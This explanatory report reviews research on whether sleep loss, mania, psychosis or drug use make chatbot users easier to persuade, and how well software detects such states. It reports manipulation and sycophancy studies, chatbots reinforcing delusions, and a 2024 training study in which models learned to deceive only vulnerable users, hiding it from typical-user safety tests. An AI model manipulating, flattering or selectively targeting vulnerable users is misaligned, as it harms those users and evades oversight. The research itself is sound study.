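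With very little extra effort, researchers could have asked participants in the 2025 study how they had slept the previous night. If a tenth had slept badly, that would have given about 7,700 poor sleepers, randomly assigned to the persuasive AI or the control condition. Researchers could then have measured the AI's effect on poor sleepers, though not whether poor sleep itself caused any difference from the other participants.

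### When the AI has instructions to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a real public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional food supplements. About a third read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one answer. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear in some conversations, and in others gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

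The table shows how many people changed sides, among those who had started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Topic | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the investment task, the odds of changing sides were 3.44 times as high with the manipulative version as with the cards (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.51). People who talked to either version were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their choice. On health, the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Participants found Gemini repetitive and unhelpful on that topic, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

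In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not, yet the two versions changed about as many people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. These percentages are rough because another AI model labeled the replies, and its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples. Someone who is already frightened might also respond to an appeal to fear differently from a calm volunteer.

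The study can't test that. Its questionnaires covered knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI and, depending on the topic, financial risk, financial knowledge or interest in health. The closest it came to measuring a state was in the health task, where people chose to consider supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. Those who chose sleep may have been sleeping badly, but they also saw different products, so comparing them with the others wouldn't separate the effect of poor sleep from the effect of the products. The researchers measured the effects only during the session.

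### A small study of "behavioural vulnerability"

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) did not compare people who had arrived in different temporary states, though its title and abstract seem closer to this question. The researchers gave 120 volunteers twelve tasks with neutral or manipulative AI replies, and inferred emotions from the volunteers' written responses after each exchange. They concluded that vulnerability depends on context and is not necessarily a fixed feature of the user, but by context they mean the wording of the message, such as whether it invokes an expert or a deadline.

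The statistics are also unreliable. The paper gives the correlation between manipulation strength and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It reports that message type explained 41% of the relevant variation in vulnerability (partial η²), but the accompanying test result, F(4,476) = 28.41, implies about 19%. The vulnerability score includes emotional reactivity, so a message designed to upset people can raise the score even if nobody follows its advice.

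A second score, for sensitivity to wording, is also flawed. Its formula is 1 minus the average change in behaviour divided by the spread of those changes. Someone whose behaviour always changed a lot, and by a similar amount, would get a low score, which the paper interprets as stable resistance. Appeals to authority may make people more compliant, as the study claims, but it provides no evidence about sleeplessness, mania or drugs.

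### Chatbots that agree with the user

In those experiments the AI argued for a position that the researchers had chosen, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports the user's own. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, in which "∝" means "is proportional to":

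new belief in a rule ∝ old belief in it × probability of the example if the rule is true

Suppose a player has to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Ten sequences fit the narrow rule, and a hundred, including those ten, fit the broad one. The player guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits that guess. If the player assumes the example was drawn at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, it has a probability of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one, so the player's belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second example chosen the same way raises it to 99%, although the broad rule is true. If the chatbot had picked at random from all hundred sequences, its first example would have had a 90% chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

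The player wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to the guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that, across many such players, examples that fit each player's guess don't change the share who favour each rule. Each player only becomes more confident in their own guess. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

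Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play the game with GPT-5.1, using "all three numbers must be even" as the true rule. When the chatbot showed random sequences that fitted this rule, 29.5% of players discovered it. Only 5.9% did when the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does, and 8.4% did when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. The chatbot's ordinary behaviour also raised players' confidence about as much as instructing it to confirm guesses did. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group, but its success rate would have been about 25% even if every dropout had failed.

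Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone. The researchers also asked 249 other researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

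Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than if they had decided alone. Users probably learned from the facts and counterarguments it provided and discounted its flattery. Less frequent AI users benefited less, which fits this explanation. Everyone who used the ordinary version also became more confident in their decision.

The two experiments differ in where people could get evidence. In the number game, the chatbot supplied every new example, while people choosing an investment could use their own knowledge and hear the other side. A man developing a private theory at four in the morning is more like a player of the number game, especially if nobody else has heard the theory. He would also have to keep discounting the chatbot's flattery. Experiments on advice suggest that sleepless people are worse at discounting a mediocre source, but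 no one has tested whether they discount a flattering one.

Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. This effect on self-image is also relevant to mania. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes in the same research, so the shifts came from versions made unusually agreeable or disagreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of people's mistaken beliefs during problem-solving tasks. These studies measured certainty and accuracy in ordinary volunteers, and none is reported to have compared people who were more and less prone to delusions.

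### Scripted users with delusions

Encouraging a psychotic person's delusions for an experiment would be unethical, so researchers can instead give a chatbot the messages such a person might write. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 conversations written by a doctor, each with 12 user messages. The first three messages express loneliness, curiosity or anxiety. In the next three, the user starts to see hidden connections, and by the ninth, the user has a fixed delusion and is withdrawing from other people. The last three ask for help with something dangerous, such as giving up medical treatment.

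The conversations come in pairs, one in which the user states the delusion and the dangerous plan openly and one in which the user disguises them as harmless requests. Another model, GPT-4o mini, rated how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 for challenging it to 2 for amplifying it, and used a similar scale for help with the harmful plan. It also checked each of the last six replies for advice to seek professional or social support.

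| Model | Confirming delusions (0 to 2) | Helping with harm (0 to 2) | Replies advising support (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

Across all eight models tested, 40% of the conversations contained no advice to seek support. Models did worse when the user disguised the delusion, and they confirmed grandiose delusions more than romantic or paranoid-style ones. This is worrying for manic users, who may present a grandiose idea as a business plan. The models date from 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

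The user's messages are scripted to become more deluded whatever the chatbot replies, so a gentle challenge at the fourth message can't change the fifth. The scores therefore measure whether a chatbot behaves well, but can't show whether good behaviour would help the user.

In *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua had the model Grok 4 play nine people with increasingly severe psychotic symptoms, so that each message could respond to the last reply. Grok 4 then graded the conversations. Of the models tested, DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o. However, a model playing a patient still follows its instructions about how ill to become, and Hua described the work as a shallow investigation.

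Human raters noticed a similar improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested both models in delusional conversations. One rater reported that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". Another wrote that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses and avoided such claims. But a third described a GPT-5 reply that redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, apparently to keep the user happy.

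Claims to be conscious, outright agreement with delusions and failure to suggest help therefore all seem to have become less common between GPT-4o and GPT-5. But Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in real conversations with GPT-5 too, and the tests of newer models in *DelusionEval* also show that the problem remains. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reports on a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages suggesting psychosis.

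### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Simulated users can also show how training might produce such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from users played by another model. Some of these users rewarded harmful replies, such as encouragement to take drugs, and the models learned to manipulate or deceive them. In one conversation, a model told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week.

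The models learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded it, and they continued to behave well with the others. An invented example shows why. Suppose a manipulative reply wins approval from 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of the rest, while an honest reply wins approval from 30% of vulnerable users and 80% of the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that is honest with everyone gets 79.0% approval, and one that manipulates everyone gets 11.6%. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable users gets 80.2%. The gain is small, but training rewards it, and a safety test on typical users would not detect the manipulation.

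Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some experiments but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler. The vulnerable users in the study had a fixed character, but a model could presumably learn in the same way from a temporary sign, such as a remark about not having slept.

It is less certain whether real users would reward such behaviour. Rathje's participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were keener to use the chatbot again, which fits the thumbs-up ratings in Anthropic's data. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and saw no trend towards more sycophancy over time. However, their results describe average users, and the models in the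 2024 study behaved badly only with a small minority of users.

### A trial with night-shift workers

Neither the human trials nor the simulations show how a real person's state affects persuasion, because the trials measured changes of mind without recording participants' states, and the simulations specified states only for simulated users. A trial could test the effect of sleep loss without harming anyone if it recruited people who will lose sleep anyway, such as nurses and warehouse staff on rotating night shifts.

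Each worker would take part twice, once at the end of a night shift and once after at least two normal nights of sleep, in random order and at the same time of day. A wrist sensor would confirm how much they had slept. An AI system would argue for answers to obscure factual questions, such as which of two moons is larger. Half its answers would be true and half false, so that the trial could distinguish people who learn readily from people who accept anything. In each session, workers would also have a neutral conversation about some questions, and on others the AI would agree with their first guess.

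Workers would give the probability that each answer was right before and after the conversation, and answer a question about the argument to show whether they had understood it. The next day, after everyone had slept, they would read the case for the opposite answer. The delay matters because a tired person might give too much weight to the correction as well. With the precisions invented earlier for the man who hoped to become famous, and a correction with a precision of 2, the possible effects of a sleepless night would look like this:

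| Effect of the sleepless night | Share of the gap the AI closes | Share of the gap the correction closes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 29% |
| Weaker hold on earlier beliefs | 50% | 50% |
| Too much weight on the AI's message | 50% | 20% |
| Weaker hold on both | 20% | 44% |

These figures assume that a night's sleep doesn't change how firmly people hold a new belief. The first conversation alone could not distinguish the second row from the third, or the first from the fourth.

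The trial would not need to be very large. Suppose the difference in persuasion between a worker's two sessions averaged 3 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers would then need about (2.8 × 15 ÷ 3)² = 196 workers for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an average difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many.

Workers should consent when rested, and be able to withdraw their data after they have slept. The researchers should exclude anyone with a history of mania or psychosis. They should tell workers in advance that some of the AI's answers will be false, correct every false answer at the end, and pay for a taxi home after the night shift. The warning might make everyone more sceptical, but it would apply equally to both sessions.

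Night workers are used to being tired, often drink coffee and have disturbed body clocks, so the results might not apply to a student who stays up for two nights. A belief about the size of a moon is also far less personal than a belief about one's destiny. But researchers could ask other groups the same questions, such as participants in existing psilocybin trials in the week after the dose.

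## How well software can detect these states

The wrist sensors in such a trial would record how much each worker had slept, but an AI assistant usually has only the user's words, the times at which they arrive, and anything it has stored from earlier conversations. In small studies, software has recognised mania and lost sleep fairly accurately in patients with a known diagnosis, or in people whose recordings the researchers had used to train it. It tends to be less accurate with new people, and when a state is rare, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

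### Signals and what else produces them

| State | Plausible signals | Other things that produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Saying so, messages all through the night, more typing errors, a changed voice, a watch's sleep record | Night shifts, a new baby, travel, two people sharing an account |
| Acute stress | Describing an emergency, faster typing, a raised heart rate | Excitement, exercise, coffee, a deadline |
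| Stimulants | Naming a drug and dose, long fast sessions, little sleep, a raised heart rate | Mania, coffee, enthusiasm for a project |
| Mania | Grand plans, jumping between subjects, many more messages, little sleep without tiredness | Starting a company, falling in love, stimulants |
| Recent psychedelic use | Mentioning a trip, talk of revelation or of being one with everything | Religious experience, meditation, grief, writing fiction |

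Users' explicit statements are probably the best of these signals. The London man who had taken psilocybin asked ChatGPT about mania himself, so nobody would have needed to analyse his typing to suspect a problem. But "I haven't slept in days" may be an exaggeration or a song lyric. Many people never mention their state, and someone who is manic may not recognise it.

The way people write is harder to interpret. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) notes that people with bipolar disorder may write incoherently or drift off the subject, but someone who is dictating on a bus or writing in a second language may do the same. An assistant that receives only finished messages also can't measure typing speed or deletions, though a keyboard app can. According to *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, people press keys more briefly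 and pause less between them when they are emotionally aroused, but the correlations between emotions and typing are small.

Software can easily record the time of a conversation, but the time is weak evidence of any one person's state. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 766 people. Those with at least moderate symptoms of depression held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. The researchers list insomnia, loneliness, caring for someone and shift work among the possible reasons.

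Comparing users with their own past behavior should work better, since some people have always written at 4 a.m. But it requires earlier conversations to compare with. The American woman who was looking for her brother was already short of sleep when she first used a chatbot, so her first conversations would have made lack of sleep part of her baseline. The Danish man started using ChatGPT far more but generally slept normally, so a detector that relied on signs of sleep loss would have missed him.

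### Mania from phones, watches and voices

*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that monitored people with bipolar disorder using phones, watches and other sensors. During mania or hypomania, its milder form, people generally moved more, slept less and communicated more.

Many of the studies report accuracy as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of mania than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some of the results were impressive:

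| Data | Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep times from a wristband, predicting mania the next day | 111 | 0.98 |
| Voice during phone calls, detecting mania | 28 | 0.89 |
| Heart rate, sleep and activity, detecting mania | 24 | 0.88 |
| Heart rate, sleep and activity over nine months, detecting hypomania | 54 | 0.85 |
| Voice during weekly calls with clinicians, detecting mania | 6 | 0.81 |

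None of the prediction models in the review had passed a test on an outside dataset. Most of the 57 studies had 50 participants or fewer, and a complicated model can easily fit the quirks of such a small group. The patients had also already been diagnosed, and telling a bipolar patient's manic weeks from their ordinary weeks is easier than finding the manic people among millions of users, some of whom are unusually happy but not manic.

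Software can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly on rare events. In the study of 24 patients, the software detected mania with an AUROC of 0.88 but an F1 score of only 0.25. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the software flags). A score of 0.25 means that at least one of them was 25% or lower.

Typing has produced less consistent results. One study classified bipolar depression from phone typing with 90% accuracy, but according to *Digital Phenotyping in Bipolar Disorder*, it followed 40 people for eight weeks, and half of them were healthy. Kutcher and colleagues describe one study that linked heavy use of the backspace key with higher mania ratings and another that linked manic symptoms with less use of it, so a developer wouldn't know which pattern to treat as a warning sign.

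### Lost sleep in the voice

Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, recorded 22 healthy women reading aloud from *The Count of Monte Cristo* before and after two nights with at most three hours of sleep. They trained software to classify 15-second snippets as rested or sleep-deprived. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the software's accuracy on rested snippets and its accuracy on sleep-deprived ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

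| How the researchers trained and tested the software | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each woman | 0.86 |
| One model, with snippets from all the women in both training and test | 0.77 |
| One model, tested on a woman it had no recordings of | 0.56 |

For a new speaker, the software was therefore only slightly better than guessing. One reason is that lost sleep made some voices flatter and others more animated. The personal models did much better, but they needed recordings of each woman after two nights of short sleep, which an assistant would rarely have. Their test may also have been easier than it seems, because the training and test snippets came from the same reading sessions. In a check for this problem, the software separated a rested session from a sleep-deprived one better than it separated two sessions in the same condition, so some of what it detected was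 probably lost sleep.

Martin, Rouas and colleagues (2021) judged in *How to Design a Relevant Corpus for Sleepiness Detection Through Voice?* that systems for detecting sleepiness from voice were not yet good enough for clinical use, despite two international competitions to improve them. Part of the problem may be what researchers are trying to detect. In the French experiment, all the women lost a similar amount of sleep, but how sleepy they felt varied widely, and a few felt no sleepier at all.

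### Psychosis and mania in written transcripts

Tests of language models often use transcripts of clinical interviews. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026) tested 11 models on 678 partial transcripts from 373 people, 78% of whom were at high risk of psychosis. One of the best models correctly flagged 93% of the high-risk cases (its sensitivity) but also wrongly flagged 42% of the other cases (a specificity of 58%). Most errors came from treating ordinary experiences as symptoms, and accuracy varied between research sites.

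*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026) used a simulated psychiatric interview of a patient with mania. GPT-5.1 judged 76% of 100 possible symptoms and signs correctly from the transcript, while 108 early-career clinicians who watched the recording averaged 68%. However, this result comes from a single case, and the interviewer was there to draw out symptoms. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet gives a model far less evidence of their mental state.

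Evidence from other languages is mixed. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity* (2025), models came close to expert ratings of people at risk of schizophrenia, even from foreign-language transcripts. Giving the model a person's earlier scores improved its accuracy, but adding their earlier transcripts did not. *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (2026) compared 51 automated measures of language in German and Russian speakers, and few beat the best simple measure of how much a person had said. Much of the apparent success of a measure of disordered thought may therefore come from differences in how much people talk. This matters in chats because message length depends heavily on what the user is trying to do.

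### Tests on chatbot conversations

Sehgal and colleagues tried to detect depressive symptoms from people's ChatGPT histories. Depression isn't one of the five states, but this is a rare test on real conversations from people who had also completed a symptom questionnaire. The best model had an AUROC of 0.59. It flagged 49% of the people with at least moderate symptoms. Of everyone it flagged, 34% had such symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while many of the histories went back months, which probably made the task harder. The researchers concluded that the model was too weak for screening.

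Software can also look for delusional statements in single messages. Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label user messages in the logs of 19 deluded users. The model flagged 80% of the messages that human raters considered delusional, and the raters agreed with 67% of its flags. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Delusional messages are probably far rarer among users in general, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong there.

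Moore and colleagues, who studied much the same logs, found that the share of the model's labels that humans confirmed depended on how the test messages were chosen. Across all 28 of their codes, humans confirmed 66% of labels in a sample chosen because the model had applied a label, but only 39% in a random sample. They advise using the tool for broad statistics or to select messages for human review, and say it cannot determine whether a conversation is delusional.

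*AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a detector that seems more accurate, with a reported balanced accuracy of 0.93. The researchers trained it on 3,000 Reddit posts, labelling each as delusion-related or not by the forum it came from. When two people read 100 of the posts, their judgements matched these labels only 80% of the time. The software therefore predicted the forum better than human readers did, perhaps by learning the subjects common in each forum. The researchers then used it to score simulated conversations, so its accuracy with real chatbot users is unknown.

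### Why most flags for a rare state are wrong

The base rate, the share of all users who are in a state at a given time, has a large effect on how far anyone can trust a flag. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These figures are invented, and better than most of the real ones above. The share of its flags that are right is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

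The table applies this detector to a million users. It uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and an invented figure of 20% for a common state such as short sleep.

| | Rare state (0.07%) | Common state (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the state | 700 | 200,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 630 | 180,000 |
| Missed | 70 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,993 | 8,000 |
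| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 96% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. For the rare state, it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,300 people who are not in that state, which is about 10,000 false flags compared with 630 true ones. For half the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.94%.

OpenAI's 0.07% figure comes from automated detection, so it can't serve as an independent check. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none were ill, so OpenAI must have used a much stricter method or corrected for false flags. OpenAI notes that even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

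A good detector of a common state would usually be right, but it would flag a very large number of people. Thoret and colleagues, for example, cite estimates that a third of adults sleep less than six hours a night. No good detector of short sleep exists for the voices of people it hasn't heard before. If sensitivity and specificity were both 56%, matching the result for new speakers, and 20% of a population were short of sleep, only 24% of the people flagged would actually be short of sleep.

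Repeated checks produce more errors. If the hypothetical detector ran every week and its errors were independent, about 41% of users who were never in the state would receive at least one false flag within a year. In practice, it would repeatedly misflag the same people, such as those who work nights or write about madness.

A second detector can reduce false flags. If it had the same accuracy as the first, made unrelated mistakes, and examined only the 10,623 users flagged for the rare state, it would leave 567 true flags and about 100 false ones, so 85% would be right. But a novelist writing as a manic character could easily fool both detectors. Waiting for more messages should also reduce errors, but it delays detection. In simulations reported in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the chatbots' concerning behaviour escalated more steeply with manic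 and psychotic users than with depressed ones, so waiting may be most harmful in the cases that matter most.

### Four people a detector might misjudge

A detector based on the time of day would flag a night-shift nurse who asks an assistant about a drug interaction at 4 a.m., and would do so every night she works. A detector based on her own habits would adjust to her schedule if she always worked nights, but rotating shifts would keep changing the pattern. She may in fact be short of sleep, which would make the flag correct, but it still wouldn't show that she is easier to persuade, because the experiments found that tired people gave more weight to advice and sometimes less to evidence.

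A founder who is about to launch a company sends 200 messages a day, sleeps five hours a night and says the product will change the world. The founder could be manic or just excited. A psychiatrist would want to know whether the founder feels tired, whether friends have noticed a change and whether the founder's spending makes sense, but the chat mostly lacks these details. A sudden change in behaviour would be some evidence of mania, but launching a company changes behaviour too. Making the detector less sensitive to enthusiasm would reduce false alarms about excited founders, but the detector would miss more people who are manic.

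Software can mistake fiction for a user's own beliefs, for example when a novelist asks for help with a monologue by a character who believes he controls the weather. Moore and colleagues told their model to ignore fiction, but still needed many rounds of revision to separate role-play from sincere statements. The model saw only the three messages before the one it was judging, so it would have missed any earlier remark that the text was part of a novel. Exempting all fiction would be a mistake, though, because one of the 19 users began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

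The fourth person writes that God spoke to her at her mother's funeral and gave her life a purpose. *Lost in Delusion* simulates a "spiritual / messianic" kind of delusion, among others, in which users believe they are having a unique awakening, receiving hidden knowledge or fulfilling a special purpose. Taken literally, that description would cover many sincere converts. Moore and colleagues exclude commonly held beliefs, including common religions and astrology, so most believers are protected from being labelled delusional, but members of small or new faiths are more at risk. A belief's popularity is a practical test for a labelling tool, but it has little to do with whether the person who holds it is well. A clinician would want to know whether the woman is sleeping, working and still close to other people, and her message about the funeral may not include any of this.

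### Detecting a risky request instead

An assistant can often recognise a dangerous request without assessing the person's state. Advice to stop an antipsychotic suddenly is risky for almost anyone who takes one. If ChatGPT had declined to argue against prescribed medication unless a doctor was involved, it would not have discouraged the London man from taking olanzapine, whether or not it recognised his mania. This rule would treat the founder and the novelist alike, and wouldn't require a company to make inferences about anyone's mental health, which the law may restrict.

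Explicit statements of danger are sometimes easier to detect than delusions. Two members of Moore's team reviewed every message that their model had labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81 (85%). For violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133 (62%). OpenAI's work on recognising risk across conversations focuses on self-harm and harm to others, and the company says the signals can be subtle and spread over many messages.

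The main weakness of filters that look for risky requests is that a conversation can do harm without containing one. For example, a man might ask a chatbot every night for its opinion on whether his theory of physics is as important as Einstein's. Each answer may look harmless when the filter checks it separately, but he may grow more certain for weeks before he asks for help resigning from his job.

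## What AI assistants do when a user seems to be in such a state

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently published rules on how ChatGPT and Claude should respond to signs of mania or psychosis. In 2025, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusions (Landymore, *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*). Most of the measures since then address distress, false beliefs or suicide, and few are meant for someone who is well but temporarily easier to persuade.

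The possible responses differ in how much they assume about the user:

| Response | What it assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a break | Only that the session is long | ChatGPT's reminders |
| Leaving a big personal decision to the user | Nothing | OpenAI's 2025 policy |
| Not affirming false beliefs | Nothing, if applied to everyone | Both companies' rules |
| Asking about sleep | That the user may be tired | Not in Claude's published instructions |
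| Giving shorter replies | That something seems wrong | Claude's instructions |
| Advising rest before acting | That the user is too tired to act safely | OpenAI's plan for sleepless users |
| Suggesting professional help | That the user may be unwell | Both companies' rules |
| Switching to another model | That the chat needs special handling | ChatGPT's routing |
| Alerting another person | That the user may be in serious danger | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact |

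### Measures that apply to everyone

ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions in August 2025. OpenAI had some reason to worry about heavy use. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes research by OpenAI and MIT that included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unwell people may use it more, so the finding doesn't show that breaks would help. A reminder is easy to ignore, especially for someone manic who doesn't feel tired.

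Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced a similar notice in 2024 for people who had been on the app for an hour. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Neither measure specifically addresses mania in adults.

OpenAI also decided that ChatGPT should respond to questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and helping the user weigh the pros and cons, rather than giving a direct answer. This may suit tired people particularly well, since the sleepless students in the advice experiment gave too much weight to a mediocre adviser's answer. A list of pros and cons can still be lopsided, as the chatbot's arguments were in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

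Both companies tell their chatbots not to affirm false beliefs, but their wording ties the rule to signs of illness. A chatbot that was equally accurate with everyone wouldn't need to recognise those signs, so it would avoid most of the errors made in trying to detect them.

### The user who feels invincible

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock, because after two nights without sleep they have realised they are invincible. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger or treat the claim as play, and could reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The company was working on an update that would make ChatGPT explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before any action.

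OpenAI is concerned here that the user will crash a car. The same advice would help someone who wants to resign or invest their savings after two nights awake, but the post doesn't apply it to such decisions. OpenAI released a broader update that October but didn't report separate results for sleepless users.

OpenAI published a sample reply to show how the updated model should respond to delusions. It addresses a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply sympathises with the user's fear but states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers breathing and grounding exercises and suggests a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. It also says that the feeling doesn't mean the user is "crazy". GPT-4o had also told the American woman looking for her brother that she wasn't crazy, but it did so while encouraging her belief, whereas this reply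 rejects the belief first.

The sample reply is more than 300 words long and ends by inviting the user to keep talking. That may comfort a frightened person, but it could keep a sleepless one chatting. By contrast, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt that gives the model instructions before every conversation, says that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off".

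Shorter replies might also reduce persuasion, as limits on length and speed seemed to do in the contest with elite debaters, but they leave less room for corrections. Assistants also don't always keep their replies short. In a July 2026 system card, a safety report released with a new model, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed answers than was desirable in some conversations about harm reduction.

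### What Anthropic tells Claude about mania and psychosis

If a user seems to have symptoms of mania or psychosis and be unaware of them, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid reinforcing the related beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. Claude is not meant to treat reasonable disagreement with it as a sign of losing touch with reality. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) already included these instructions for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. By November, Anthropic had added that Claude can validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs, and that it should raise concerns kindly without revisiting what it said earlier in the conversation.

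Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to avoid making claims about a user's mental state and not to name a diagnosis the user hasn't mentioned. The model must also raise concerns about possible mania, which is hard to do within those limits. It could do so by describing what the user has written, for example that they haven't slept since Friday and plan to sell their house, and explaining why that is worrying.

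Asking a user about their sleep would assume less than suggesting they see a doctor, and the answer could help distinguish an excited founder from a manic one. Anthropic doesn't mention asking about sleep in its instructions for Opus 5, but it does tell Claude not to ask "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis. Clinicians usually use such questions to find out whether someone is in danger. Asking about sleep is much milder, but a cautious model might avoid that too.

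Fable 5.1 also has instructions about illegal drugs, which *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) identifies as new. The model should not give doses, but it should give potentially life-saving information, such as the signs of an overdose or dangerous drug combinations, and it can refer users to harm-reduction websites. This could help keep someone physically safe while they use a chatbot as a trip sitter, but the instructions don't cover the insights people bring back from a trip.

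Published prompts don't fully show what users experience. Willison found that Claude also receives instructions that Anthropic hasn't published. An automated comparison on his blog showed that Fable 5.1's prompt no longer contained explicit rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking. The prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so another company can build a companion app on Claude without them, although Claude's training would still affect its replies.

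### Switching models

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI was starting to send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Signs of acute distress could trigger the switch. By October, OpenAI was also moving sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer.

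Switching models can protect a user from a sycophantic one without any mention of their mental health. But it overrides the user's choice, and a sudden change of tone may upset them. It also depends on detection, and software that looks for distress may miss a cheerful manic user.

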